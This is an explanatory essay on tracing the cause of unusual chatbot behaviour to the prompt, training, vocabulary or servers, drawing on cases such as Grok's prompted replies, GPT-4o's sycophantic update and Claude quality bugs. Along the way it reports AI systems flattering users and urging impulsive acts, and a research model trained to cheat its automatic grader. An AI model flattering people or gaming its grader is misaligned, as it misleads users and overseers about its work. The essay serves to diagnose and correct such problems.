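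The theme appeared in unrelated conversations, which usually suggests that it comes from the model, but a system prompt included in every conversation can have the same effect. The timing is a better clue, and it suggests the prompt, because the theme began and ended within a day and a company can change a prompt in minutes.

SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the topic. A model's explanation of its own behaviour deserves some weight when the supposed cause is in the system prompt, because the model receives the prompt as text. It deserves much less when the supposed cause is training, because the model has no record of how developers set its weights. Models also invent explanations, so Grok's answer became strong evidence only once xAI had confirmed the change.

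xAI reversed the change and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. It has since posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to The Decoder (2025).

In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI again removed a directive. This time the model itself seems to have contributed more to the behavior. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that developers first train such models on unfiltered online text, and that xAI's changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. If he is right, the prompt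 brought out behavior the model had learned in training, and the same prompt might have had a milder effect on another model.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from its monitoring and users' feedback. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

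OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to training. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

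Each change had looked beneficial on its own. But three changes can produce eight versions of a model, including the old one, and testing the old model and each change separately covers only four. Restoring the old version showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which part. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI says the weekend's prompt change mitigated much of the harm, even though the problem had come from training. Fixing a problem by changing the prompt therefore doesn't show that the prompt caused it.

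The tests before release failed for a different reason. OpenAI had given the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test. When a company assigns users at random, this is an excellent way to separate the model's effect from the users'. But OpenAI looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve, and none of its release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

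### Faults in the service

Bugs in the service, rather than the weights or the prompt, led to complaints that Claude had become worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, describes two of the bugs. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3.

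In its technical post-mortem of 17 September, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three separate infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and selected lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic took too long to notice the faults, and it credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them.

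The incident affected the Claude app, Claude Code and the API, so a developer who called the model directly could have seen the same faults and wrongly concluded that Anthropic had changed the weights.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in the spring of 2026, to three changes in the company's coding tool and related products. This time the API was unaffected.

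| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools |
| An instruction to write more briefly | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

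The complaints looked like one broad decline, but the three changes affected different users at different times. None of them was in effect between 10 and 16 April, so someone who tested Claude Code that week would have found nothing wrong. The complaint "Claude has got worse" fits all three changes, while "Claude forgets why it made an edit" points to the deleted reasoning. Defining a theme precisely therefore makes its cause easier to find and its cases easier to count.

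A fault in the service can also look like a quirk of the model. In autumn 2025, some users of Codex found that it switched languages in the middle of a sentence. One English explanation of some code ended in Korean. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens the software may pick. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions and produced sequences unlike those the model had learned from.

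The team found the language switching during a wider investigation of complaints that Codex had become worse. It found several small causes rather than a single large one. These included slightly poorer results on some older hardware and a loss of accuracy each time Codex summarised a long session to free up space.

### Advertisements in the vocabulary

The gambling slogans that OpenAI's models produced in 2026 may have originated before training. Developers first use a program called a tokenizer to build a model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. The program merges strings of characters that often occur together in a large sample of text. Advertisements repeat the same phrases across many websites, so whole slogans can become single tokens.

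ifanr argues that this happened in the vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024. It cites a study in which advertisements made up 98% of the Chinese tokens with six or more characters. The previous vocabulary didn't have this problem, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and its longest Chinese tokens were ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

Developers usually remove advertisements from a model's training text. If OpenAI did so, its models had tokens for slogans that almost never appeared in that text, so the tokens were close to meaningless to them. *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that ChatGPT couldn't translate the Chinese slogans.

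ifanr thinks that the model that writes chat titles sometimes fails to stop when a title is complete. It then continues with gibberish, which often means an advertisement. One faulty title included some of the model's working, with a reminder to use one to four Chinese words, so the model did continue past the end at least once.

OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation. The vocabulary is probably not enough to cause the slogans by itself, because they almost vanished from the main replies as OpenAI released new models, presumably with the same vocabulary. The slogans would then come from the vocabulary, and the failure to stop would determine when they appear. A filter could remove bad titles quickly, but replacing the vocabulary would mean training a new model from scratch.

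### Locating the cause

An analyst can often find the responsible layer by changing one part of the system at a time and measuring the theme again. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from an earlier stage of training or an earlier release.

| Test | If the theme disappears, suspect | If the theme persists, suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Call the model through the API without the product's system prompt | The product's prompt, memory, settings or other features | The weights, or servers and software that the API also uses |
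| Keep the product but remove its system prompt, or one line of it | The text removed, perhaps in combination with this model | The weights, another feature or the service |
| Send the same requests to different servers | The original servers or the software on them | The weights, the prompt or software that all the servers share |
| Run an earlier checkpoint with the same prompt, settings and servers | Training after that checkpoint | Earlier training, the vocabulary, the prompt or the service |
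| Repeat the training without the suspected reward or data | That reward or data | Another part of training, or a cause outside it |

The API is a natural place to start because outsiders can use it. The gambling slogans appeared there, so ChatGPT's and Codex's instructions were unlikely causes. But an API test has to use the same settings as the product. Claude Code sends a value with each request that controls how long the model reasons, so a developer who leaves it out may be changing the reasoning length as well as the instructions.

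A single line of a prompt can have an unexpected effect. Anthropic instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final answer. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, using a broader set of tests, and found that the instruction had lowered performance on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

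Removing a line from the prompt shows whether the theme depends on it, and adding the line to an otherwise empty prompt shows whether it is enough to produce the theme. The Nerdy prompt alone would probably have produced the goblin theme in GPT-5.4, but not in a model without a trained tendency to mention goblins.

Faults in the service are hard to reproduce because they may affect few requests. If a bug affects 0.25% of sessions, someone who tries 20 sessions has about a 5% chance of seeing it, and would need about 1,200 sessions for a 95% chance. Recording which server handled each reported conversation is more efficient. OpenAI added this to Codex's feedback command and could then trace a complaint to the exact hardware. It also tested different versions of Codex and two months of prompt changes, and found that the prompts weren't responsible.

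Staff may also use a different version of the product than customers do. At Anthropic, an internal-only experiment helped hide the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. A separate change in how Claude Code displayed the reasoning also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the versions meant for customers. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. In response to such problems, OpenAI moved its staff entirely to the public version, and Anthropic did so in part.

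Earlier checkpoints help most when the prompt stays the same. For example, when ChatGPT was swearing in August 2026, TechRadar noted that OpenAI had revised its published rules for its models that same week, but couldn't say whether the company had meant to allow more swearing. Users could have compared ChatGPT's new models with the July ones, which Codex still ran. But Codex has its own system prompt, which might have caused any difference.

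Retraining without the suspected cause gives the best evidence about training, but only someone with the training data and a lot of computing power can do it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how precise the test can be. In these experiments, a language model acts as a judge and scores another model's outputs, and the judge's hidden preference, such as one between elephants and tigers, can pass to the model through the scores. To isolate the preference, the researchers had two judges with different preferences score every output and used the reward

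r = c + αs

c is the average of the two scores, and s is half the difference between them. r is the first judge's score when α = 1 and keeps only what the judges agree on when α = 0. Setting α to 0 removed the hidden preference in both cases tested, and the model still learned the required format. The part of the reward that carried the preference accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance, so a developer could easily overlook such a side effect, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

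### Is a prompted behaviour the model's disposition?

The definition of a disposition as P(theme | context, model) covers behaviour that a system prompt causes, since the prompt is part of the context. Given its altered prompt, Grok had a high probability of bringing up "white genocide". But this is weak evidence about Grok in particular, because most models would follow a similar instruction. The model's own contribution is the behaviour that goes beyond the prompt's instructions, and an analyst can estimate it by giving the same prompt to other models.

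On this measure, the May replies came almost entirely from the prompt. The goblins came largely from the model, since the part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published contains instructions to be playful but no reference to creatures. "MechaHitler" was probably in between.

Users always encounter Grok with a prompt, so behaviour caused by the prompt is as real to them as any other. This is a good reason to hold xAI responsible for it and to include it in an assessment of the product. But a developer who wants to use the same model with different instructions needs to know which behaviour will remain without the prompt. It is therefore clearer to say that Grok on X had the disposition in May 2025, and that GPT-5.5 itself has a disposition to mention goblins.

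The distinction matters for the remedy because a new prompt may only partly suppress a habit that comes from training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of those in their test. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced this to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming problems whose automatic grader it could cheat. It then cheated in 54.7% of its responses under an ordinary helpful prompt and in 53.6% under one that forbade cheating.

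A change in training worked much better. Zhao and colleagues penalised the model whenever its behaviour without a system prompt moved away from the original model's. Cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept most of its improvement at programming.

A prompt also affects only the product that contains it. To stop Codex from mentioning goblins, OpenAI added a line that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). It also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for people who want the creatures back. Developers who use GPT-5.5 in their own products have to write such a line themselves.

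The opposite mistake would be to retrain a model when a bad prompt or a faulty server caused the behaviour. Retraining would take much longer than fixing the prompt or server, which could go on producing the same behaviour with the new weights.

Prompt changes are still useful as a quick measure while a company prepares a slower one. OpenAI changed the prompt about two days after it finished releasing the sycophantic update, then took roughly another day to restore the old model. It also planned longer-term changes to both training and prompts, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

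Any correction can also create a new theme. In September 2026, users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every reply with their name. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, they complained that it never used their names unless asked. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that ChatGPT told some users it had instructions to avoid names, and that in one case it used generic pet names instead. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI explained that the company had asked the previous model to use names less often and had overcorrected. He didn't say whether it had done this through the system prompt or training. In December, OpenAI began releasing another correction to bring the names back.
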